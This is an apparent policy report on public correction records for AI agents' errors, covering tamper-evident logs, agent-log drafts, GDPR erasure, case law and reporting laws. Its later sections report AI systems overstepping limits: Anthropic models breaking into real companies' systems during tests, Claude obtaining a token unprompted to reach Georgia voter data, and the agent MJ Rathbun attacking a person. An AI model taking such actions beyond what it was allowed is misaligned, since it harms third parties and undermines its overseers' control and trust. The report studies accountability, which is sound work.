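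The design also lets an agent register a hash of its saved memory, called a seal, without showing the memory to the registry. At the start of the next session, the agent hashes the memory again, and a mismatch means the memory has changed. This helps the agent detect tampering, including by its operator, but not its own mistakes. A note that wrongly reads "March unemployment: 4.1%" would pass the check every time. If the operator corrected the note without registering a new seal, the agent would find a mismatch and might mistake the correction for tampering. A correction to an agent's memory would therefore need its own log entry.

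The 1F916 Protocol Project bars registries from calculating or publishing reputation scores from the claims they hold. It gives no reason, but the ban seems wise for corrections because a score that fell with each retraction would penalize the operators who look hardest for errors. The ban applies only to registries, so others could still compute scores from the entries they can see.

### Valid according to whose key?

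The registry can export an agent's record as a file that anyone can check offline. The checking software has to return one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the software found |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All the proofs work, and a witness whom the person checking already trusted has confirmed that this log extends one it saw earlier |
| Consistent but unwitnessed | All the proofs work with a registry key obtained separately, but no such witness has confirmed the log |
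| Unanchored | All the proofs work, but every key came from the file being checked |
| Diverged | A proof failed, a key was wrong, a witness refused to sign, or a witness saw a conflicting log |

A pass or fail result would hide the difference between "witnessed" and "unanchored". Anyone can invent a spotless history for an agent, sign it with a new key and put that key in the file. Every signature will then match, because the forger supplied the key used to check it.

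The project's own software had this flaw. Two outside reviewers examined it within a day, one by reading the code and one by running it. Each found a different case in which the software checked a signature against a key from the very file it was verifying. The project then found the same flaw in the default check given in its instructions.

It also found that the software accepted forged proofs. To check a proof, the software repeatedly halves the number of entries in the log, using an operation that in some programming languages keeps only the last 32 bits of a number. The software therefore treated a log of 2³² + 1 entries, about 4.3 billion, as a log of one entry. It stopped before linking the old root to the new tree, but its final test still passed. No log for a few hundred agents will reach that size, but a forger could claim that it had.

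The project says it fixed these defects, and the August draft has new rules to stop other developers from repeating them. The flaws were in one program and don't cast doubt on Merkle trees, but they show that a subscriber who sees a reassuring verdict is relying on whoever wrote the checker. An independent checker, written from the specification alone, would help expose such mistakes, but nobody had built one by August. The project won't consider its first version ready until two independent developers have built such checkers and got identical verdicts on the same test files.

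By its own account, the project runs a registry for a "self-governing community of more than 600 AI agents". It doesn't report how many of them have ever retracted a claim, so the number of agents is evidence that the software runs but not that agents use it to admit mistakes.

*The Agent Record*, from the 1F916 Protocol Project, is an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it lapses after six months unless somebody renews it. The IETF lists *The Agent Record* as an individual submission, and the current version expires on 13 February 2027.

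### Standards and drafts for public logs

The 1F916 Protocol Project presents its design as a special case of SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which is further along. In June 2026, the IETF published SCITT's architecture as a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, titled *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It sets out how to log signed statements about products. *The Agent Record* wrongly cites it as RFC 9902.

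Under SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about a subject and sends it to a logging service. The service checks the statement against published rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. SCITT's examples come from software, such as a statement that a program has passed a security scan, but the service can log a statement without interpreting its content, so a statement could also give an unemployment figure.

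An issuer who learns that the quality of a product has changed should register a new statement under the same issuer and subject. Under this rule, the briefing's operator could register 4.1% and later 1.4% under "regional unemployment, March", and anyone who looked up that subject would find both. But if the statistical office revised its figure to 1.5% a month later, the operator would register a third statement in the same way. The standard has no label to distinguish the correction to 1.4% from the update to 1.5%, so an agent log built on it would have to add one.

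SCITT also lets others contradict the issuer. The statistical office could register its own statement about the same subject without the operator's permission, if the service accepts the office's signature.

*The Agent Record* takes the same approach as SCITT, but its registry signs strings of text, whereas SCITT requires a particular binary format for signed statements. Standard SCITT software therefore couldn't read the registry's entries without conversion.

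Other proposals apply SCITT to agents' conduct. The *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (2026) would log what an agent did, what it tried to do and what it was blocked from doing. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) wants someone other than the operator to hold the evidence, because operators can change their own logs.

A public log can also track agents without recording what they publish. In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, Hood (2026) proposes such a log for the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a suggested system for agents' network requests. The log covers five types of event: an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. If the operator suspended the briefing's agent over the 4.1% figure, the log would show the suspension and the operator's stated reason, but no correction. Developers can define other event types, so they could add one for corrections.

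In Hood's design, the platform that issued the agent's identity signs every entry, and the agent can't submit any. As Hood argues, this stops an agent from forging its own record or leaving things out, but the agent's operator usually has more reason than the agent to hide an embarrassing error, and the operator may also run the platform. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could refuse valid entries, backdate them or show different logs to different people. The draft, which is set to expire on 27 November 2026, leaves the rules for witnesses, the main defence against showing people different logs, to a later version.

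### Private logs of what agents did

Researchers have also built systems that log agents' actions. These audit trails are not correction records, but they could supply the evidence for the "cause" field.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had used, which software it was running, and which other agent, if any, had asked for the action. The system encrypts the details and regularly posts a hash to a public blockchain. The operator can give an auditor the key to one action without revealing the others.

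For the briefing, an auditor might ask for the keys to the records of the agent fetching the official table and publishing issue 12. Together, these records could show that the agent had the right table and still published 4.1%. They wouldn't show how the digits got swapped, because the recorder omits the model's reasoning by design.

This protection takes little time, storage or money. In tests on simulated work, recording an action typically took 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Posting one hash for every 100 actions would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost blockchain, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. At that rate, an operator who logged 100 statements a week would pay about 12 cents a year.

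*Right to History* describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a log on the user's own computer. It typically takes 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handles about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. It records what an agent reports having done but doesn't check whether the report is true. It also doesn't log the actions it refuses. In one test, it logged all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones.

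PunkGo's log can't protect the public from the computer's owner either. Someone with full control of the machine can stop the program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. That may be acceptable for people who want to monitor their own agents, but an operator could erase the 4.1% this way unless outsiders had already saved a tree head.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that saves the record of an entire run in a sealed folder of files and can replay the run using the model's saved responses. In ten test scenarios, the system captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios were supposed to produce. In a test with 314 machines, it lost no records but could take in at most 61.6 requests a second.

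Ojewale and colleagues built a small free library that adds human decisions to the technical log, such as who approved a new version of a model and who waived a safety check. They say the overhead is modest but give no measurements.

The systems differ most in who can read the entries and whether a correction gets an entry of its own:

| Proposal or system | What it records | Who can read it | Is a correction a separate entry? |
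|---|---|---|---|
| 1F916 Protocol Project | Agents' keys, histories, claims and memory hashes | Anyone can get the proofs; memory stays private | Yes, as a retraction or dispute |
| Birkholz and colleagues (SCITT) | Signed statements of any kind | A public log, though entries may be encrypted or only hashes | Yes, but with no standard label |
| Hood (AGTP) | Five events in an agent's life | Anyone | No |
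| *Right to History* | Agents' actions | The computer's owner | No |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Agents' actions | Hashes are public; details need a key | No |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Entire runs | The operator and anyone it sends a copy | No |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Changes to models, approvals and incidents | The organisation and its auditors | Only for incidents with the system |

### Errors that nobody enters

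All of these systems protect entries once they are in the log, but none can make an operator enter an error. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can refuse to register statements or register only some of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness was not one of their goals, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace. *The Agent Record* recommends that registries give a signed receipt for each entry, which would expose a registry that accepted a correction and then dropped it, but not an operator who never submitted one.

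Outsiders can put the 4.1% error on record without the operator's cooperation, through a dispute in *The Agent Record* or another issuer's statement under SCITT. This would be an accusation rather than an admission, and it could be wrong, but anyone could compare it with the official table.

The other party to an action could also record it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a recent design called Notarized Agents, in which the services an agent uses sign receipts for the requests they receive. Only the agent's owner can read those receipts. If the company that emails the briefing published similar receipts, the operator couldn't deny that issue 12 had gone out with 4.1% in it, though somebody would still have to notice that the figure was false.

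Signatures show which key signed an entry, but not who decided what it would contain. A signature on MJ Rathbun's attack could have helped rule out an impostor, but it wouldn't have settled whether the agent acted alone, because an operator who controls the machine can generally use any key stored there.

*The Agent Record* requires registries to state who holds each key, such as the agent or the platform it runs on. This helps an inspector judge what a signature means, but the draft gives no way to check the statement. The 1F916 Protocol Project claims that its design "removes operator deniability". That claim is fair for silent edits, which would fail the hash checks, but too strong for decisions, since an operator can still order a post and blame the agent.

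Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that anyone who approves an action should sign the approval in a way that ties it to them. A signed approval would be good evidence that a particular person agreed, but a missing one would be much weaker evidence that nobody did, because the operator could have given the instruction by a route that the recorder doesn't cover. Someone who holds the signing key can also sign something false, and as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out about *NovaFabric*, no later check would detect it.

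The briefing's operator could publicly accept responsibility for everything signed with the key. An inspector could then ask the operator about the 4.1% without first proving whether a person or the agent wrote it.

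## When should an entry be removed or kept private?

The false 4.1% can stay in the briefing's log permanently because it isn't about anyone. Quoting it helps people who copied the number and probably doesn't spread the error much. But suppose the agent also summarises court news, and reports that a local accountant has a conviction for fraud when she has never been charged. A correction in the usual form would quote that sentence and so keep her name next to the word "fraud" for as long as the log exists. It could also bring the accusation to employers and neighbours who had never heard it.

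### The murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence, according to a complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed on his behalf. The story was false, but ChatGPT had got his home town and the number of his sons right, which would make it more convincing to people who knew him. When he complained, OpenAI sent a template reply.

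noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story, which noyb put down to its new ability to search the web, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. In an earlier noyb case, about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had said that it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the data.

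Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the Holmen case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint. It isn't settled whether a statement invented by a model counts as personal data. Jansen suggests in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen has a good case by that test, because ChatGPT presented the invented murders as news and gave his full name.

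A public correction record would have been a poor remedy for Holmen. ChatGPT told the false story about him in a private conversation, and a public entry would have made it public. The complaint did that too, but that was his choice. An operator who finds an error in a private conversation should correct it there and include it in a public count of errors without publishing the text.

The user's permission to publish a full correction may not be enough, because conversations often involve other people. The Data Protection Commission warned on 4 December 2026, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, that an agent connected to someone's email or messages can read messages from other people, who probably don't know about the agent. If the agent misquotes one of their emails, a full correction would publish the email.

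### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), covers information about identifiable living people. Four of its rules matter most for a correction log:

| Rule | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate personal data without delay |
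| Rectification, Article 16 | Correct inaccurate data when the person asks, and complete incomplete data, if necessary with an added statement |
| Erasure, Article 17(1) | Delete data on certain grounds, for example that the operator no longer needs it or used it unlawfully |
| Copies, Article 17(2) | After publishing data that it must now erase, take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants links and copies erased |

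Under the last rule, an operator who deletes the sentence about the accountant and tells nobody has probably not done enough.

The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions for freedom of expression and information, legal duties and official tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The archiving exception applies only if the archiving is in the public interest and erasure is likely to make its purpose impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one name from a thousand corrections would rarely do that, so an operator can't rely on this exception simply by calling its log an archive. The exception for legal claims is more useful here because the accountant might sue, and it could justify keeping a private copy of the sentence as evidence.

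A later entry can sometimes count as rectification even if the false one stays visible, according to *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB says that in other cases rectification requires erasing the false data, but it gives no test for telling the two apart. A sensible test would be whether the old entry can still hurt the person once people have read the new one. A wrong job title with the right one beside it is probably harmless, but people may still suspect someone of fraud after reading that the accusation was false.

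The EDPB published draft guidelines on blockchain in April 2025 and finalised them in July 2026 with very few changes, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. The guidelines mainly cover blockchains that many parties maintain together, and only partly cover a log controlled by one company. But the GDPR applies to both, and the EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking it. An operator who hasn't planned for deletion may have to delete the entire chain.

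The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR, but its member states want to keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, October 2026). Operators should therefore keep assuming, as the EDPB does, that even a hash of personal data can be personal data.

### Hurbain v. Belgium

The leading European case on changing a public archive concerned an accurate article. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper Le Soir named a doctor, G., who had caused a crash that killed two people while under the influence of alcohol. He received a suspended sentence in 2000 and was legally rehabilitated in 2006. In 2008 Le Soir put its archive online for free, and the article became the first Google result for his name. He asked the paper to delete the article or remove his name from it, and it refused.

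The Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with the letter X. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that this did not violate his freedom of expression (Tomlinson, 2023).

The court started from the principle that archives should stay authentic, reliable and complete. Someone who wants an archived article changed has to show serious harm to their private life, and judges should choose the measure that suits the person's legitimate aim while restricting the press least. They have to weigh seven things:

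1. the nature of the information;
2. the time since the events and since publication;
3. whether the information is still of interest;
4. whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since;
5. the harm from keeping it online;
6. how easily people can find it;
7. the effect on freedom of expression, especially of the press.

Hurbain had argued for adding a note to the article instead. The Belgian appeal court rejected this because a note would have left the stigma in place indefinitely, and the European court accepted that reasoning. Patients who read the article would still have learned about the crash, even with a note saying that G. had served his sentence.

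A false accusation doesn't necessarily have to be removed. In an earlier Polish case, the same court held that judges shouldn't rewrite history by ordering the removal of all traces of an article, even one that had unjustifiably attacked people's reputations. It also considered that the people attacked had not asked for a rectification. Adding a note helps more with a falsehood than with an embarrassing truth, because the note can warn readers not to believe the claim.

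For the accountant, most of the seven points favour removing her name. She isn't well known, the accusation is serious, and the public has an interest in knowing about the agent's mistake but not whom it affected. The record would be almost as useful with her name replaced by X. If the agent had falsely accused a government minister, readers would have a stronger interest in knowing which one, so naming the minister in the correction would often be better.

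Sixteen press and free-speech organisations warned the court that news outlets might delete articles just to avoid being sued. An operator might likewise decide that a correction record isn't worth the legal risk. The court answered that publishers need to weigh these interests only when someone asks, and that the person asking has to substantiate the harm.

A removal can also fail. The Belgian appeal court upheld the order in 2014, but according to the European Court of Human Rights, the government and G. said that in late 2021 people could still find the full article through the site's search. An operator who removes a name should search for it afterwards.

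### Taking text out of an append-only log

The usual technical answer is to put only a hash in the log and keep the text somewhere the operator can delete it. If the text was short or predictable, the hash can still be used to identify someone after the text is deleted, although the EDPB (2025) said in a summary of its draft that "the proof alone can't be used to identify anyone".

Someone who has the hash of "Unemployment is 4.1%" and guesses the form of the sentence can recover the figure by trying every value from 0.0% to 100.0%, which takes at most 1,001 attempts. For the court item, they could try the name of everybody in a city of 500,000 people, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. An employer who already suspects the accountant needs only one attempt. The hashes are easy to get because the inclusion proof for one entry can contain the hash of its neighbour.

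The remedy is for the software to add a salt, a long random string, to the text before hashing it. Someone who doesn't know the salt can't check whether a guess at the text is right. The briefing's log has no salts so far, and the operator can't add them to old entries without changing the tree, so the decision to use salts has to come before a log's first entry.

Salts work best for text that was never public. While the court item is on the website, its salt has to be there too so readers can check the item against the log. Taking both down stops people from later guessing the text and confirming it against the log, but anyone who saved both can still prove what the agent wrote.

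| Method | What stays in the log | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash, with the text elsewhere | A code that means nothing without the text and salt | Later readers can't see the original, and the operator has to maintain a second store |
| Encrypt each entry with its own key, then destroy the key | Unreadable text, in every copy of the log | Nobody may have kept the key, and the encryption has to remain unbroken for as long as copies exist |
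| Redactable ledger | Replacement text that matches the old hash | Whoever can make replacements can also make dishonest ones |
| Visible marker | The date, the ground for removal and who decided | People learn that something was there, and may go looking for it |

A redactable ledger typically uses a special hash function with a secret key. Whoever has the key can find a second text with the same hash, which nobody can do with an ordinary hash function. An operator with the key could replace the accountant's name with X, and every old proof would still work. But the operator could also change 4.1% to 1.4%, and no witness would notice. Splitting the key between several independent parties reduces this risk, but a redactable ledger is still a poor choice for a log meant mainly to stop the operator from rewriting it.

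The EDPB also describes cryptographic commitments, which serve the same purpose as a salted hash. The strongest kind, called perfectly hiding, reveals nothing about the deleted text, even to someone with unlimited computing power. However, such a person could make the commitment match a different text, so it is slightly weaker evidence of what the agent originally wrote.

For most correction records, the best combination is a salted hash in the log and a visible marker on the page. Readers can then see that the operator removed something, and the rest of the log still passes every check.

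### How existing logs handle removal

Operators of transparency logs generally try to keep personal data out, because they can't take it out later. Sigstore's signing program displays a warning before people sign that their email address may go into a public log and that nobody can remove it. Certificate logs have no procedure for deleting a single entry, only for closing a whole log.

A warning is reasonable for a programmer who chooses to sign software, but the accountant never chose to be in the briefing. Proposals for agent logs will have to address cases like hers. The 1F916 Protocol Project requires a registry to leave retracted claims unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the right to erasure if the claims are stored as readable text.

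An operator could start a new log each year, so that a court order to delete a log would destroy only one year of corrections.

### Passwords, software flaws and dangerous instructions

Some text is harmful even though it isn't about anyone. If an agent publishes a working password, the operator should change the password first. The old one is then useless, and the operator can record what happened in the entry. Software can catch many secrets before they reach a log. In a test of his system, Seyedkazemi Ardebili planted 14 types of credentials, including passwords, and a repaired set of rules removed all of them while leaving nine harmless lookalikes alone. The system then signs a statement that it removed a secret, without revealing the secret. The rules work because credentials, unlike false accusations, tend to follow recognisable patterns.

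If an agent has released software with a security flaw, publication of the full correction should be delayed. Publishing it on the day of discovery would show attackers how to exploit the flaw before users could install a fix. The operator can log a salted hash of the entry that day, tell users to stop using the affected version, and publish the text and salt once there is a fix or after a fixed deadline, such as the 90 days that security researchers often allow. The hash then proves that the operator wrote the entry on the day of discovery. Without a deadline, an operator could keep an embarrassing entry private for years by claiming to be still working on a fix.

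Instructions for making a weapon, or images that are illegal to possess, should never enter the log in readable form, because everyone who keeps a copy of the log would then have them. The entry can instead give the type of content, the dates and the reason for removal. If outsiders can add disputes to the log, the operator needs to apply the same rule to those disputes, because someone could otherwise post illegal material to force the log to close.

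### An entry for a false conviction

Here is a public entry for the accountant's case. The operator has used salted hashes from the start.

| Field | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Original statement | Issue 31, court news, item 3. Text removed; its salted hash is entry 212 |
| What was wrong | The item said that a named person had a conviction for fraud. This is false: the person has never faced a charge |
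| If you copied it | Delete the claim and the name, and tell anyone you sent them to |
| Published | 3 March, 08:00 |
| Discovered | 3 March, 15:30, by the person named |
| Corrected | 3 March, 16:10 |
| Cause | The agent attached a real conviction to the wrong person |
| Removal | 3 March, 16:10, at the person's request. Ground: false criminal accusation against a private individual |
| Original text | One sealed copy, kept for possible legal claims and open to an outside auditor |

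Someone who copied the claim can find it from the issue and item numbers, and an inspector can see that the agent made a serious error and that the operator removed it 40 minutes after hearing of it. The cause is left vague because, if the entry explained that the agent had confused the defendant with the main witness, anyone could look up the witness.

People who read issue 31 remember the accused woman's name, so they should also learn that she is innocent. If she agrees, the operator can email those subscribers a correction that names her. They have already seen the accusation, so they would learn only that it was false.

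She may also want the public entry to name her, because someone who finds the accusation in an old newsletter and searches for her name won't otherwise find the correction. Holmen wanted publicity and G. wanted privacy, so the operator should ask her which she prefers. If she prefers privacy, the operator can give her a signed letter with the original sentence, its salt and its inclusion proof. She can show the letter to an employer who has seen a copy of the accusation, and the employer can check that entry 212 is about her.

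Operators could abuse this by claiming privacy whenever an error is embarrassing. MDPI gave privacy as the reason for some of its silent changes. The marker makes false excuses easier to catch because an auditor can compare the sealed text with the stated reason. An inspector counting the agent's errors should count item 3 like any other.

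## Who should have to keep the record, and what would make them do it?

An operator who publishes entries like the one about the accountant does so by choice and can stop when the list becomes embarrassing. Making the record compulsory requires deciding who keeps it. That could be the agent, its operator, the company that developed the underlying model, the platform that hosts the agent's work, or an independent registry.

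### Five candidates

| Candidate | Does it know about the error? | Can it fix the page? | Can anyone punish it for hiding errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Only if it checks its work or someone tells it | Yes, if it has editing access | No, because it has no money and no legal standing |
| Operator | Often, from logs, sources and complaints | Yes | Yes, if people know who the operator is |
| Model developer | Rarely, though it may see a pattern across many customers | No, but it can improve the next model | Yes |
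| Hosting platform | Only if somebody complains | It can add a notice or remove the page, but doesn't know the right figure | Yes |
| Independent registry | Only if somebody reports it | No | Yes, but punishing it does little to make operators report errors |

The operator is the best choice to keep the record, because only the operator is likely to know about the error, can correct it and has something to lose. The agent can write the entries, but a court can't fine it.

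This fails when nobody knows who the operator is. Nobody knew who operated MJ Rathbun in the six days after its attack on Scott Shambaugh. None of the companies behind its various models could have stood in for the operator, but GitHub, which hosted the account, was in a better position to do so. Platforms could require every agent that publishes to have a named contact, and could keep a copy of each agent's correction record in case the operator disappears.

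A developer that runs its own agents is also their operator, and may be the only one able to find their errors. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed records of its security tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real companies. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A registry could not have listed the break-ins before that review. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, is dated a month after Anthropic's announcement, and its summary is labelled "AI generated". Registries are more useful for storing copies of records and collecting complaints from outsiders.

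### Forty errors each

Competition makes voluntary records hard to sustain. Suppose two agents, Alder and Birch, each publish 1,000 claims, 40 of which are false. Alder's operator finds and admits 36 of its errors, and Birch's admits four.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 40 |
| Errors on the correction record | 36 | 4 |
| Errors still unflagged | 4 | 36 |
| Errors expected in 200 unflagged claims chosen at random | 0.8 | 7.2 |

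Alder and Birch make errors equally often, but Birch is worse to rely on because 36 of its false claims still stand without a warning. A reader who counts corrections, though, will think Alder is nine times worse. If subscribers choose by that count, Alder's operator loses business to Birch's and has a good reason to stop publishing corrections. Admitting errors may reduce trust even without a competitor, as it did for the CBC.

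The last row of the table shows how random audits could reverse this. An auditor picks 200 claims at random from those without a correction and checks them against their sources. Alder has four errors left among 964 such claims, so the auditor should find 200 × 4/964, or about one. Birch has 36 among 996, so the auditor should find about seven. The counts will vary by chance, but Birch's sample will have more errors than Alder's over 99% of the time.

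From these results, the auditor can estimate that Birch's corrections cover roughly a tenth of its errors and Alder's cover nearly nine-tenths. Subscribers who used these estimates to choose between the agents would reward Alder's operator for its candour.

An audit will change what operators do only if leaving an error unlisted costs them more than listing it. An audit of 200 claims in about 1,000 has a one-in-five chance of catching any given unlisted error. If admitting an error costs an operator $100 in lost subscriptions, hiding it is cheaper unless being caught costs more than $500. With a sample of only 50 claims, that threshold rises to about $2,000. These figures apply only to errors the operator already knows about. To make looking for others worthwhile, the penalty would also have to exceed the cost of the search.

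At ten minutes a claim, checking 200 claims takes about 33 hours. The auditor also needs a complete list of what the agent published, because an operator who chooses which claims to submit will leave out the doubtful ones. The auditor has to pick the sample after publication, so that nobody knows in advance which claims will be checked.

Birch's operator can also escape a bad audit by closing Birch and launching the same software as Cedar, with an empty correction record. The 1F916 Protocol Project's design keeps a separate log for each agent, so Cedar would get a new one. To prevent this, a record should cover all of an operator's agents, past and present. An operator can still set up a new company, but that takes more effort than choosing a new name. Readers can protect themselves by treating an empty record as a lack of information about the agent.

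### Acknowledged errors that nobody fixes

Finding and admitting an error may not be enough to get it corrected. Freilich and Price argue in *Uncorrected* (Boston University Law Review, 2026) that mistakes in information from the US legal system very often remain even when they are widely known. As a result, builders put houses in mislabelled flood plains, and people lose jobs when background checks report crimes they didn't commit.

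Freilich and Price blame a lack of support for public ways of correcting records, weak private ways of doing so, poor communication between institutions and too much reliance on self-interest. Self-interest does little to correct errors like the 4.1%, which mislead many people slightly. Freilich (2024) had earlier proposed that government databases create a way to retract wrong information, as scientific journals do. Retraction would still leave many copies uncorrected, as the evidence on retracted papers shows.

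Someone therefore has to insist on a record, as browsers did when they refused certificates that weren't in a public log. Nobody has that much power over what agents publish, but several companies have some. Large customers could write a correction record and a yearly audit into their contracts. Search engines could rank agent-written pages with no named operator lower, and AI companies could decline to collect those pages.

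### What companies must report to governments

Several new laws require AI companies to report serious failures to a government, but almost certainly none of them would cover the false unemployment figure.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline for most reports | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | 15 days | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
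| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of such models | 72 hours | 2027 or 2028 (summaries differ) |

The EU's high-risk category covers systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. Providers must build these systems to log events automatically, and both providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The logs are audit trails for inspectors and won't be public. The EU has postponed the rules for most of these systems from August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates. According to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, the delay covers record-keeping and incident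 reporting.

A company that builds an agent on its own general-purpose model generally sends its reports to the EU's AI Office. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, most other deployers (the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system) report to national authorities. That would probably include the briefing's operator, who runs an agent on somebody else's model.

Since August 2026, an EU rule has required anyone who publishes AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The operator must therefore tell readers that an AI wrote the briefing, but doesn't have to tell them that it got a number wrong.

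The American laws cover only the most serious dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only a state's attorney general can enforce them, so people harmed by an AI system can't sue under them. In Illinois, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState says most of the Illinois law takes effect in 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028.

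California's reports are also mostly secret. SB 53, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires a developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services the date of the incident, why it qualifies, what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from the public records law. Instead, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly anonymised summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027. Illinois also exempts certain reports from disclosure and plans an anonymised public summary from 2028, as Hoodline (2026) reported before the governor signed the bill.

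This secrecy is reasonable for its purpose, since an agency may need to hear about a security flaw before attackers do. But people who relied on a false statement need to know which statement was false, and they can learn that from a public correction, not from a confidential report or a yearly total. An operator can publish a correction without waiting for the agency. If the error is also a reportable incident, the operator should report it to the agency and publish a correction.

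### Claude and the Georgia vote data

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which probably disclosed more than these laws required. It describes four kinds of things its model Claude had done without permission, including getting round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, both to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked it not to.

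Two weeks later, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) named one of the agencies in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*. While working on a statistics project inside Anthropic, Claude had requested a token, without being asked, to query a dashboard run by the US state of Georgia. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the dashboard's contents were normally available for a fee, that Claude took only aggregate counts, and that the company had since added measures to block such actions. Wickert and Groves (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* that the October post appeared to refer to this case.

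It is still unclear whether Claude got past a paywall. Curi and Isenstadt attribute the claim that it did to both Anthropic and Georgia officials. But the secretary of state's office told reporters that the information was available through its free public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). The office's spokesperson told Wickert and Groves that Claude had accessed public information "just as anyone else in this country can". Publishing the dashboard's address and the request Claude sent would probably settle this. Officials also haven't said when Claude accessed the information, so outsiders can't work out how long Anthropic took to discover or disclose the incident.

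Anthropic deserves credit for going first. It had the logs, changed its own systems and told the people affected, as an agent's operator should. But the affected organisations had a say in what the public learned, and their interests may differ from the public's. A source told Curi and Isenstadt that federal officials had urged Georgia to disclose the matter sooner and that it didn't. A duty to publish should therefore not depend on the affected party's consent, except where the entry would expose private information or an unfixed flaw.

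### Defamation and the reward for prompt correction

American defamation law already rewards prompt correction. Many states have retraction statutes, which limit what people can win in court if a publisher corrects a false statement in time. Under section 48a of California's Civil Code, someone who wants full damages from a news publication has to demand a correction within 20 days of learning about the statement. The publisher then has three weeks to print one about as prominently as the original. If it does, the person can recover only the financial losses they can prove.

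Suppose the accountant lived in California and lost a $5,000 contract because the agent had called her a fraudster. If the operator corrected the claim as the statute requires, she could sue for the $5,000. If it refused, she could also claim for humiliation and damage to her reputation, and for punitive damages if she proved malice. An entry in a log that few people read probably wouldn't count as a correction, because a correction has to be about as prominent as the accusation.

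California's rule covers electronic publications that carry news at least once a week, so a weekly briefing might qualify, but a chatbot's answer probably wouldn't. Texas's statute is broader and covers all kinds of publication. In 2025, a Georgia court applied Georgia's statute to AI in Walters v. OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely said that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. It also held that Walters couldn't get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked for a correction.

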